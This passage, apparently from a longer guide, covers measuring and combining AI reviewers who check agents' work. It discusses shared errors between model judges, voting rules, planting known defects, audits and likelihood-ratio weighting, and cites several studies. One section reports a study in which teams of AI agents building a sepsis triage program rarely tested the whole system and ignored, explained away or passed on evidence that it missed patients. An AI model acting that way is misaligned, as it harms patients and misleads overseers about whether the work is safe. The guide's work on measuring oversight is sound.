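These results undermine the common practice of saving money by using a more careful check only when the reviewers disagree. In Zhou and Lin's tests on false numbers, that policy still let through 20.1% of the false claims, because the panel had unanimously accepted them. Checking every claim the majority accepted stopped all the false ones. But it left the majority's rejections unchecked, so only 58% of the true claims were accepted, compared with all of them when every claim was checked.

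The evidence a panel receives also has to suit the type of error. When a simple search engine supplied the passages for the scientific claims, the panel still accepted few false ones (about 2%), but the share of true claims it accepted fell from 60% to about 30%. In another test, the false claims contradicted themselves, so a careful reader could reject them without a source. The panel accepted 1.3% of these from memory and 13.8% when it had a passage for each. The judges may have focused on comparing each claim with its passage and checked less carefully for contradictions within the claim.

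Adding a reviewer built on a different kind of model helps less than one might expect, because different kinds of model often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two classifiers with three ordinary language models on 5,003 judgments of essays, chatbot replies and other texts. The classifiers return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text, while the language models reason before they answer. In the cases where one classifier, Jev, was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the other classifier, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

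The researchers also had a classifier decide the cases it was sure of and pass the rest to a language model. This saved money, but even with the most favourable cut-off it was at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge. Some of what counted as shared errors may be the judges reading the instructions the same way. On most of the rating tasks, nearly all the judges gave lower scores than people did, which could happen if the people followed conventions that weren't in the instructions.

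### Voting and searching

The studies so far count every judge's answer to the same question. Looking for defects is different because one reviewer who finds a real defect is enough to show that the work needs fixing. The choice of rule for combining reviewers' judgments makes a large difference.

Suppose that each of three reviewers flags a third of defective outputs and 10% of sound ones, independently of the others within each group. If one flag is enough, the panel misses a defective output only when all three reviewers miss it, so it finds 1 − (2/3)³, or 70%, of defective outputs, but it also flags 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, of sound ones. If at least two reviewers must agree, it finds 26% of defective outputs and flags 3% of sound ones. The last column assumes that 20% of outputs are defective, as in the first section's example.

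| Rule | Defective work flagged | Sound work flagged | Share of unflagged work that is defective |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One reviewer | 33% | 10% | 16% |
| Two of three must flag | 26% | 3% | 16% |
| Any of three may flag | 70% | 27% | 9% |
| Any of three may flag, but half the defects are invisible to all | 48% | 27% | 15% |

The majority panel catches fewer defects than a single reviewer, and the work it approves is no safer. But its verdicts are right 83% of the time, compared with 79% for the single reviewer, because it raises fewer false alarms, so a team that measured only accuracy would think the panel was an improvement.

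The last row shows the effect of a shared blind spot. No reviewer on this panel can detect half of the defective outputs. Each reviewer finds two thirds of the other half, which is still a third of the total. Three reviewers together find 48%, and adding more of the same kind can never raise that above 50%, while false alarms keep increasing with each new member.

Voting makes sense when each reviewer would usually get the answer right and nobody can check the answer directly. For defects, it is usually better to collect every finding and test each one. If one reviewer supplies an input that crashes the program, the crash still matters even if two reviewers who never tried that input approved the work. Most of the rejections in Shen and colleagues' experiment came with a failing input or a command that showed the problem, so a program can often check whether a finding is real. This removes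 many of the false alarms with little effort and keeps most of the panel's extra detections.

When nobody can reproduce a finding, reviewers need another way to settle it, and breast screening offers a model. In many programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram separately, and a third reader or a discussion settles any disagreement. Because the extra review goes to disputed cases, a mistake that both readers make still gets through, as happened in Zhou and Lin's tests.

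### Dividing the work among specialists

A panel can give each reviewer a different speciality, such as security or speed. In *When Single Agent Is Enough*, Li, Dam and Ahmed (2026) tested whether this produces better code reviews. They compared Hydra Reviewer, a system of 18 agents that each examine a different aspect of a code change, with a single prompt containing all 18 agents' instructions. In Hydra Reviewer, another model then filters and merges the agents' comments. Both approaches used GPT-4o-mini on 328 changes to Java programs.

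The researchers also built a second pair of systems whose agents could use tools, such as a defect predictor and a style checker. In one, a single agent had all the tools. In the other, each agent had one specialist tool and decided when to hand the work to another agent.

| System | Comments judged fully accurate | Comments that asked for a real improvement | Tokens processed per review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
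| 18 specialists | 48.6% | 89.3% | 47,222 |
| One combined prompt | 55.8% | 94.7% | 1,610 |
| Team with one specialist tool each | 74.9% | 79.6% | 35,031 |
| One agent with all the tools | 63.6% | 97.8% | 3,667 |

The 18 specialists used 29 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) as the single prompt and produced worse comments. The team with tools was more often fully accurate, but a fifth of its comments asked for no real improvement, and it used nearly ten times as many tokens as the single agent.

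This is weaker evidence against specialists than it seems. Other models scored the quality of the comments, but nobody counted how many known defects each system found, which is where dividing the work ought to help. Each system also merged its findings into one comment, so a specialist's finding could have been lost. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and a current model might gain either more or less from concentrating on one aspect. Still, the result means that anyone who proposes a team of specialists should first compare it with one reviewer who has the same checklist.

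### When everyone assumes that someone else will check

Panels whose members can talk to each other, or who each own part of the job, also face the problem psychologists call *diffusion of responsibility*, in which people are less likely to act against a harm when others could act instead. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same behaviour in teams of AI agents.

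In the main experiment, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both with the data provided, so the agents had to choose how far to favour safety over cost. The researchers compared a single agent with a team in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers, all running on the same model.

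With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. Testing a model on its own therefore gives little idea of how a team of its copies will behave.

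None of the six review arrangements the researchers tested reliably brought the team back to the single agent's level. In each, a reviewer had to approve each programmer's part before it counted as finished. The researchers tried a separate reviewer for each programmer, programmers who reviewed each other, and the manager as the only reviewer, then repeated all three with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but was unreliable overall.

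The records suggest that this happened because agents in teams were less likely to run the complete program on real data, and so less likely to see that it missed patients. When they did see it, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to somebody else. On the sepsis task, differences in whether anyone tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. On the news task, the connection between these behaviours and the gap was clear for only one model. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled the behaviours after being told how each run had turned out, which may have influenced its labels.

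In Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments, the most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible did not work reliably. The agents were building the system as well as reviewing it, and all were Claude models, so a panel of outside reviewers may behave differently. It is still sensible to name one reviewer who must run the complete output and has the authority to stop it. Otherwise, several reviewers can each approve their own part while nobody tests whether the parts work together.

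### What happens with people

Engineers discovered the problem of shared errors decades before models could review work. In the 1970s, some proposed making software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a vote among the versions' outputs. The method relied on separate teams making different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

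Researchers asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They gave the students the same specification and told them not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

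The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 cases. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply about 127 such cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program.

The students had made the same mistakes without copying. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that when three points lie on a straight line, the angle at one of them can be either 0 or 180 degrees. The common faults affected students from both universities, and the program by the student with the most experience in this kind of software contained several. Some parts of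 the problem were easy to get wrong, and the researchers did not blame the specification.

Voting among three programs would still have cut failures by a factor of at least 19. The average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while the published counts imply that two or more of three randomly chosen programs would have failed together on about 37. If failures had been independent, that figure would have been about 1, so anyone who assumed independence would have underestimated the rate of joint failures more than thirtyfold.

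This outcome is better than Kohli's, largely because each program was right more than 99% of the time. When a program did fail, the others usually didn't fail with it, so they could outvote it. The result may not carry over to reviewers who each miss half of the defects.

Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and the researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how teams develop their software would do little to prevent the faults that make versions fail together. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that models have made it inexpensive to write many versions of a program, which makes the question practical again.

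People seem to repeat each other's errors less than models do. Kohli estimated from the human labels that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the language tasks, about twice as many as the nine models. Kohli drew the labels at random from everyone who answered, so the estimate may not apply to ten colleagues with the same training. Li, Dam and Ahmed cite two studies from 2015 in which code changes tended to be of higher quality when several people had reviewed and discussed them. But projects may choose more reviewers for some kinds of change than for others, so the extra reviewers may not fully explain the difference.

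### When a second reviewer is worth its cost

A second reviewer matters only for the work that the first one approved. Let *q* be the share of that work that is still defective, *s* the share of those remaining defects that the second reviewer finds, and *f* the second reviewer's false alarm rate. The second review is worth having if:

*q* × *s* × cost of a missed defect > cost of the review + (1 − *q*) × *f* × cost of a false alarm

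The important quantity is *s*, the share of defects missed by the first reviewer that the second catches. It can be far below the second reviewer's ordinary detection rate. Suppose, as before, that the first reviewer finds a third of defective work, so that *q* is about 16%, and that a false alarm wastes 15 minutes. If the second reviewer is just as good and fully independent, *s* is one third. Ignoring the small cost of running a model, the second review is then worthwhile if a missed defect would waste more than about 24 minutes. If half the defects are invisible to both reviewers, *s* falls to one sixth, and the threshold rises to about 49 minutes.

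Suppose the second reviewer can instead find only the defects that are invisible to the first, and finds a third of those. This reviewer catches one defect in six when tested alone, half as many as the other candidate, but is the better choice for the panel because *s* is now one quarter and the review breaks even at about 32 minutes.

The cheapest alternative to a second reviewer is another run of the first. Song found that two fresh sessions of the same model had only about half of the planted errors they detected in common, so a second run usually finds something the first missed. A different model has to do better than that second run to justify any extra cost or trouble. It may well do so, since the overlap between different models was somewhat smaller in the same test, but Kohli's results give reason not to expect much from changing the developer alone.

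Giving the second reviewer different evidence is likely to make a larger difference. If the first reviewer reads the code, the second could run it, query the database or compare the agent's report with the record. The two could also have different tasks. One could look for requirements the agent missed and the other for changes nobody asked for.

In the country-code example, a second model, whichever company made it, can't tell from the same script and query results that nine of the 412 customers live in Ukraine. But a copy of the first model could find all nine if it also received the customers' postal addresses.

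## Measuring how often reviewers are wrong

Whether a second reviewer is worth adding depends on how many defects it would catch that the first one missed. A team has to measure this on its own agents and tasks, along with each reviewer's detection and false alarm rates, because it can't get those numbers from published studies of other teams' work. The easiest figures to collect are how often reviewers agree, how much work they approve and how developers rate their comments, but none of these measures how many defects got through.

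Two reviewers who approve everything agree perfectly and miss every defect. Chang and Zhang (2026) prove more generally, in *Multi-Agent Screening*, that if reviewers base their verdicts on the same representation of the work, no statistic calculated from the verdicts alone can distinguish a correct consensus from a wrong one. The unanimous mistakes in Kohli's study, described earlier, are an example.

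Approval rates also don't measure how many defects reviewers miss. In an example by Chang and Zhang, AI reviewers pass 200 of 1,000 papers to human experts, who find 120 of them acceptable. Nobody reads the other 800, so the AI reviewers may have found every acceptable paper or as few as 13% of them (120 out of 920). Similarly, if reviewers reject 200 of 1,000 outputs and 120 of those prove defective, 60% of the rejections were right, but any number of the 800 approved outputs could be defective. Developers' ratings don't help measure this either, as the earlier results for Gemini Code Assist showed.

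### Planting known defects

The most direct test is to give the reviewer work whose defects somebody put there. The idea is old. According to Briand, El Emam and colleagues, in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Mills proposed it for software testing in 1972. For a reviewer of agents' work, the procedure could be:

1. Take 60 finished outputs that people have checked thoroughly. Copy them, so that no planted defect can reach users, and put one defect in each of 30 copies.
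2. Confirm that each defect really breaks a requirement, and discard any that the machine checks catch.
3. Mix the 60 copies and give them to the reviewer with the usual instructions and evidence.
4. Count a defect as caught only if the reviewer identifies it. Count rejections of the 30 sound copies as false alarms.

Suppose the reviewer catches 18 of the 30 defects, or 60%. A small sample leaves a lot of room for chance, and a simple way to allow for it is to add two successes and two failures. With *x* catches out of *n*, let *p* = (*x* + 2)/(*n* + 4). The 95% interval is then:

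*p* ± 1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/(*n* + 4)]

For 18 out of 30, this gives about 42% to 75%. The same rate on 120 defects would give 51% to 68%, so halving the width of the range takes four times as many defects.

Steps 2 and 4 matter more than they may seem to. In *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), twelve models reviewed hardware designs, half of which were supposed to contain bugs. Six of the 120 "buggy" designs actually worked correctly and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of the bugs the models had apparently missed. Reviewers can also reject defective work for the wrong reason. Llama 3.3 70B, an older model, rejected 74% of the buggy designs but correctly explained the bug in only 41%. It also rejected 41% of the correct designs, so some of its catches were probably luck.

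Planted defects may be easier to find than real ones. Briand and colleagues cite this as an old objection to planting defects. Mahmud tested it on 42 designs that had both a real bug, written by a model, and a planted one, made by changing a single operator. The twelve models missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). Kumar and colleagues found a far larger gap, but their real code changes were also much longer. A team can reduce the problem by putting back defects from its own history, preferably ones that reviewers missed at the time.

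The method also works for documents. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) used 145 planted errors in research manuscripts. Some changed a number in the abstract so that it contradicted the results, such as a speed-up changed from 2.25 times to 2.5 times. Others strengthened a claim, such as changing a method that "performs comparably" to earlier ones into one that surpassed them all. Others reversed a statement that the rest of the paper still supported.

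A reviewer's measured detection rate depends on the mix of defects in the test. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), which also planted errors in papers, a system called Reviewer3 found 35.4% of the errors about experiments but only 10.0% of the errors in reasoning. A test with equal numbers of each would put its detection rate at about 23%. If nine in ten real errors were errors in reasoning, the true rate would be under 13%. The test set should therefore have roughly the same mix as real work, or the team should calculate a rate for each type of defect and weight it by how common that type is in real work. Calculating separate rates requires many more defects, because a rate based on only a few is imprecise. If the reviewer catches three out of five, the confidence interval runs from 23% to 88%.

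A reviewer's test set should exclude defects that machine checks catch, because the reviewer never sees them in practice. Suppose a team plants 100 defects, and its machine checks would catch 50. The reviewer finds 40 of those 50 but only 10 of the rest. The reviewer's detection rate is 50% overall, but only 20% on the defects that the checks miss. For the same reason, a second reviewer's test set should consist of defects that the first one missed.

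### Auditing approved work

Planted defects can only test for problems that somebody thought of. To learn what gets past the reviewer in real work, somebody has to examine approved outputs in depth:

1. List everything the reviewer approved in a given period and pick a sample at random. Checking suspicious items as well is sensible, but they don't belong in the estimate.
2. Give the auditor more time and better evidence than the reviewer had, such as access to the database or the original sources.
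3. Mix in a few rejected outputs and hide the verdicts, so that the auditor doesn't assume that everything is sound.

If the auditor finds no defects in 100 items, the defect rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, a random sample of 100 would contain no defects about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ = 0.048). As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the defect rate after a clean audit of *n* items is 3/*n*, so a claim that the rate is below 1% needs about 300 clean items. This assumes the auditor catches every defect. If the auditor catches only 80%, the limit for 100 clean items rises to about 3.7%.

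An audit can also be used to estimate the detection rate. In the example above, the reviewer correctly rejected 120 of the 1,000 outputs and approved 800. An auditor checks 100 of the approved outputs and finds 10 defective, which suggests that about 80 of the 800 are defective. The reviewer caught about 120 of 200 defective outputs, or 60%. The interval for 10 out of 100 is about 5% to 18%, which puts the detection rate between about 46% and 74%.

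*Auditing the Judge* (2026) recommends comparing improvements in the defect rate of approved work only on the same body of work, because that rate also depends on the base rate of defects before review. One team's approved work may contain fewer defects than another's simply because its agents make fewer mistakes.

Audits take a lot of expert time, but the sample does not have to grow with the number of reviewers. Chang and Zhang calculate that checking 192 of the 800 unread papers in their example would estimate the number of missed papers to within 50, with 95% confidence, whether three reviewers or thirty had made the selection.

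### Comparing two reviewers' finds

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. This method, *capture-recapture*, also works with two reviewers who examine the same work separately:

1. Have each reviewer list defects without seeing the other's list.
2. Check that the defects are real, and match up those that appear on both lists.
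3. Multiply the two totals and divide by the number of shared defects.

Suppose one reviewer finds 8 defects, a second finds 6, and 4 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's defects, so it probably finds about half of all defects. Since it found 6, there should be about 12 (8 × 6/4). Together the reviewers found 10 different defects, so about 2 remain unfound. A single output rarely contains this many defects, but *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) notes that the counts can be added up over many items.

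The calculation assumes that the reviewers find defects independently and that all defects are equally easy to find. If the work contains ten more defects that neither reviewer can detect, the counts are still 8, 6 and 4, so the estimate stays at 12 although the true number is 22.

Tests on software inspections suggest that this bias is common. Briand and colleagues applied several versions of the method to inspections in which software professionals at NASA read requirements documents with known defects. The typical estimate was too low, and no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, the best versions had a median error of 5–16%. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also concluded that the method underestimates the number of remaining faults. Both studies used human inspectors,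 and models seem to share more errors than people do, so the estimates for a panel of models are probably worse.

A rough estimate may still be enough to decide whether to review the work again. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) gives the example of a team that wants to find at least 57% of defects. Its inspectors find 20 out of 30, but the method wrongly estimates a total of 24. The team therefore thinks it has found 83% of the defects when it has found 67%, but both figures meet its target. In the paper's simulations, Chapman's version of the method led to the best decisions of the six tested. It adds 1 to each of the three counts before the calculation and subtracts 1 from the result, so counts of 8, 6 and 4 give (9 × 7/5) − 1, or 11.6 defects.

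It is safest to treat the estimate as a minimum. Chang and Zhang prove that it is one whenever one reviewer finding something doesn't make the other less likely to find it. In their example, two of the reviewers each found 30 acceptable papers that nobody else found, and both found another 6 that no other reviewer did. The selection therefore missed at least 150 acceptable papers (30 × 30/6), so the reviewers had found at most 44% of them all. But the estimate can be too high if the reviewers specialize in different areas. A security reviewer and a speed reviewer may share almost no finds even if each has found everything in its own area.

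### Measuring error correlation

If two reviewers examine the same planted defects, the results also show how far their misses overlap. Suppose reviewer A catches 18 of the 30 defects and reviewer B catches 15:

| | B caught it | B missed it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A caught it | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| A missed it | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Total | 15 | 15 | 30 |

Both reviewers missed 9 defects. Independent reviewers with the same detection rates would both miss about 6 on average, and would both miss 9 or more only about 3% of the time. The previous section's formula gives an error correlation of (0.3 − 0.4 × 0.5)/√(0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 0.41, which can be used to calculate the effective number of votes. As in Zhou and Lin's study, the calculation excludes work without defects.

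The second row of the table shows what B would add as a second reviewer. B catches half of all the defects but only 3 of the 12 that A missed, or 25%. With so few cases, the interval runs from about 9% to 54%, so a team deciding whether to add B needs a larger set.

The table can also be used to test the capture-recapture method. From the reviewers' finds alone, the method would estimate 18 × 15/12, or 22.5 defects, with 1.5 still unfound, but 9 are unfound.

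### Checking a model judge against people

A model can save time by deciding whether a reviewer's comment identifies the planted defect, or by replacing the person in an audit, but the team then needs to test the model too. People should label a random sample of the items it judged, without seeing its answers, and the team should calculate the model's detection and false alarm rates separately.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use these two rates to correct a judge's raw results. In terms of rejections, with *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false alarm rate, their formula becomes:

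share of work that is defective = (share rejected − *f*)/(*d* − *f*)

Suppose a judge rejects 70% of defective outputs and 10% of sound ones. If it rejects 40% of all outputs, about half are defective, because (0.4 − 0.1)/(0.7 − 0.1) = 0.5. If it rejects 13%, only 5% are defective. The 70% and 10% rates are also estimates. If they came from 100 defective and 100 sound outputs, the estimate that half are defective would be uncertain by about 9 points either way, even if the judge had rated a huge number of outputs.

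Such a correction can change a conclusion. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a student comparing two versions of a system prompt (the standing instructions to a model). A model judge's scores show no measurable difference. The student then labels 15 random outputs from each version without knowing which version produced each one. The labels show that output length affects the judge's scores differently for the two versions, and after the correction the new version is better.

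People's labels aren't perfect either. Pereira and colleagues had three developers classify 60 review comments. Their model judge matched the majority label on 71.7% of them, while agreement between pairs of developers ranged from 0.48 to 0.75. Agreeing on a written definition of a defect before labelling starts should prevent some of these disagreements. One of the study's three judges also rated the comments of all nine reviewing systems as more useful than the other two judges did, so a comparison between reviewers is fair only if the same judge scores them all.

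### When to measure again

A new agent model may make different mistakes, so the old detection rate may no longer apply even if the reviewer hasn't changed. As described earlier, OpenAI's reviewer found fewer confirmed problems in code written by Codex than in code written by people.

A reviewer also needs to be retested when its model or instructions change. When Mahmud asked models to trace the logic of a design and give their reasons before their verdict instead of after it, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%, mostly because it rejected fewer correct designs.

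An error rate measured on one kind of task can be far too low for another. Zhou and Lin's panel accepted only 1.3% of the self-contradictory claims described earlier, but it accepted 42.9% of claims containing false numbers, 19.8% of false scientific claims and 11.1% of claims with swapped names.

Gradual changes are harder to notice. When Zhou and Lin replaced only a tenth of the self-contradictory claims, a fresh test detected the increased risk in nine of ten trials for false numbers, but only three for names and four for scientific claims. It therefore makes sense to audit a few approved outputs every week as well as after each known change, and to add every defect that gets past review to the planted set.

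## How to weight the verdicts

Once a team has measured its reviewers' detection and false alarm rates, it can calculate how likely an output is to be defective after any combination of verdicts. Simply counting approvals ignores those rates. A reviewer who misses two defects in three then counts as much as one who misses one in ten, and an approval counts as much as a rejection, although the two are rarely equally strong evidence.

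### From verdicts to a probability

A rejection multiplies the odds of a defect by *d*/*f*, and an approval multiplies them by (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*), where *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false alarm rate (see the first section). This multiplier is the verdict's *likelihood ratio*, the probability of that verdict on defective work divided by its probability on sound work.

The ratios multiply if the reviewers are independent, both on defective work and on sound work. With *b* for the base rate:

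odds of a defect = *b*/(1 − *b*) × the likelihood ratio of every verdict

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each verdict gets a weight and a program can add the weights. A positive weight raises the estimated probability of a defect.

Suppose 20% of outputs are defective. Reviewer A flags 60% of defective outputs and 10% of sound ones, while reviewer B flags 33% and 5%.

| | Approval multiplies the odds by | Weight | Rejection multiplies the odds by | Weight |
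|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reviewer A | 0.44 | −0.81 | 6.0 | +1.79 |
| Reviewer B | 0.71 | −0.35 | 6.6 | +1.89 |

The odds before review are 1 to 4, or 0.25. If both reviewers approve, the odds become 0.25 × 0.44 × 0.71, or about 0.078, which is a probability of 7%. The same result comes from counting 1,000 outputs:

| Verdicts | Defective | Sound | Probability of a defect |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
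| Both approve | 54 | 684 | 7% |
| A rejects, B approves | 80 | 76 | 51% |
| A approves, B rejects | 26 | 36 | 42% |
| Both reject | 40 | 4 | 91% |

Although B finds far fewer defects than A, B's rejection is slightly stronger evidence of a defect because B raises half as many false alarms. B's approval is weak evidence because B approves 67% of defective work. An approval multiplies the odds of a defect by at least the share of defects the reviewer misses, so even if B never flagged sound work, B's approval would cut those odds by only a third.

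If six reviewers like B approve an output and a seventh rejects it, a majority vote would release it by a wide margin. Yet the probability of a defect would be 17%, only slightly lower than before the review.

### The optimal-weights theorem

The best-known rule for weighting votes gives each voter a single weight. It comes from the economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush, who published it in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). If independent experts choose between two equally likely answers, and expert *i* is right with probability *p*ᵢ, the rule most likely to find the right answer gives each expert's vote the weight

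*w*ᵢ = ln[*p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ)]

and picks the answer with the larger total. An expert who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4. Two years later, Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, extended the rule to answers that are not equally likely and to mistakes that are not equally costly. Each of these adds one more term to the sum.

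The theorem assumes that an expert recognises either answer equally well. For a reviewer, the detection rate is then *p* and the false alarm rate is 1 − *p*. A rejection multiplies the odds of a defect by *p*/(1 − *p*) and an approval multiplies them by (1 − *p*)/*p*, so their weights have the same size and opposite signs. The theorem is the special case of the likelihood-ratio rule in which a reviewer has the same error rate on sound and defective work.

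Reviewers of agents' work usually don't fit that case, and assuming they do can be dangerous. In the example, A judges 84% of all outputs correctly and B judges 83% correctly. If a team used those figures as *p*, it would conclude that work approved by both has a 1% chance of being defective, when the true chance is 7%.

*First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2007) covers the general case, in which a voter's error rates on good and bad proposals can differ. It measures how informative a voter is by dividing the likelihood ratio of an approval by that of a rejection. The result is 13.5 for A and 9.4 for B, so A's verdict moves the odds more overall, even though a rejection from B is stronger evidence than a rejection from A.

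### Turning the probability into a decision

Whether a 7% risk is acceptable depends on the cost of each mistake. If releasing a defective output costs *L* times as much as holding back a sound one, it makes sense to release only when the probability of a defect is below

1/(1 + *L*)

With *L* = 20, the limit is 1/21, or about 5%, so approvals from both A and B are not enough. In Nitzan and Paroush's form, *L* adds one more weight, ln 20, or +3.00. Adding it to −1.39 for the base rate and −0.81 and −0.35 for the approvals gives +0.45, which is above zero, so the team should hold the work back.

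No verdict from these two reviewers could change that decision. Even two approvals justify a release only if a missed defect does less than about 13 times as much harm as a false alarm. Nitzan and Paroush similarly show that a decision-maker should act without consulting the experts when no combination of their votes could change the decision.

The team could add a third reviewer. If that reviewer had a 5% false alarm rate, it would need to catch about 40% of the defects that both A and B miss. The team could also improve the agent, since two approvals would be enough if fewer than about 14% of its outputs were defective before review.

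### Voting rules compared

Suppose the team adds reviewer C, who flags 50% of defective outputs but also 20% of sound ones, independently of the other reviewers. The table compares several rules on 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are defective. Holding back one sound output counts as a loss of 1 unit.

| Rule | Defects released | Sound outputs held back | Total cost if a released defect costs 3 | Total cost if it costs 20 |
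|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hold back only if all three reject | 180 | 1 | 541 | 3,605 |
| Hold back if at least two reject | 107 | 26 | 347 | 2,166 |
| Follow A alone | 80 | 80 | 320 | 1,680 |
| Weighted sum, set for a cost of 3 | 54 | 116 | 277 | 1,188 |
| Any one reviewer can veto | 27 | 253 | 333 | 789 |
| Hold back everything | 0 | 800 | 800 | 800 |

"Unanimity" can mean two opposite rules. Requiring all reviewers to agree on a rejection lets nearly every defect through. If they must all agree on an approval, each reviewer has a veto, which stops most defects but also holds back almost a third of the sound work. Majority voting falls in between, and here it costs more than following A alone.

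The weighted sum has the lowest cost when a defect costs 3 units. At that defect cost, either A or B can block an output, and C's verdict never changes the decision. No rule based on counting votes would do this. When a defect costs 20 units, the weighted sum gives the same decisions as the veto, so C's verdict decides the outcome whenever A and B both approve. A team therefore can't decide how much a reviewer matters without deciding what a defect costs.

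At the higher cost, even the best rule saves only 11 units compared with holding everything back, so the team needs better evidence more than a better voting rule.

Weights also matter less when reviewers have similar abilities. In an example by Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, three committee members are wrong 20% of the time and two are wrong 35% of the time. The best weighted rule is right in 90.2% of cases and a simple majority in 89.0%. If reviewers are similar and mistakes have moderate consequences, a team can reasonably just count votes, provided it considers those consequences when setting the number of rejections needed.

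### Discounting reviewers who share errors

All these calculations assume that the verdicts are independent. Suppose a team runs A twice and gets two approvals, but the second run always repeats the first. Multiplying both ratios gives a 4.7% chance of a defect, just under the 5% limit, so the team would release the output. The true chance is still 10%, because the second approval added no information.

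The team can find the correct discount by measuring B's rates on work that A has already approved. If B catches 33% of all defects but only 15% of those that A misses, and still raises false alarms on 5% of sound work, B's approval multiplies the odds of a defect by 0.85/0.95, or 0.89, instead of 0.71. The probability of a defect after two approvals is then 9%, only slightly lower than the 10% after A's approval alone. The team needs a separate set of rates for work that A has rejected. With three or more reviewers, the number of combinations grows quickly, and few teams will have enough known defects to measure them all.

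Ignoring the dependence between judges can reverse a conclusion. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example with three judges, two of which usually agree because they share training data and prompts. On one item, those two disagree and the third votes yes. A rule that uses each judge's error rates but assumes independence gives "yes" a probability of 96.8%. The correct probability is 3.8%, because that pattern of votes is 25 times as likely when the answer is no.

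The same researchers tested a method that estimates the dependence from the votes themselves, using six models as judges:

| Task | Plain majority | Weighted, assuming independence | Weighted, allowing for shared errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Is a summary correct? | 60% | 61% | 68% |

These gains are much larger than those for Kohli's nine judges, where reweighting barely helped. The method learned from 1,000 to 3,000 items per task. Because it uses only patterns in the votes, it cannot detect a defect when every judge approves the work just as they would sound work.

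### When the error rates are uncertain or unknown

Measured rates can produce absurd weights when the sample is small. If a reviewer raises no false alarms on 30 sound outputs, the measured false alarm rate is zero and a single rejection gets infinite weight. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, show that when reviewers' abilities are only estimated, no rule is best for every possible set of true abilities.

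A simple remedy is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count. For a reviewer who caught 18 of 30 defects and flagged none of 30 sound outputs, the detection rate becomes 19/32 and the false alarm rate 1/32. A rejection then multiplies the odds of a defect by 19, which is strong but not conclusive evidence. The adjustment also pulls the weights of a reviewer with very few test results towards zero.

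A team with no known answers at all can still estimate error rates from the pattern of agreement. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, introduced the method for patient records in which nobody knows the true answer. For approvals and rejections, it works like this:

1. Treat the majority verdict on each output as a provisional answer.
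2. Compare each reviewer with those answers to estimate the detection rates, the false alarm rates and the base rate.
3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each output is defective, as in the examples above.
4. Estimate the rates again, counting an output with a 70% probability as 0.7 of a defective output and 0.3 of a sound one. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers settle.

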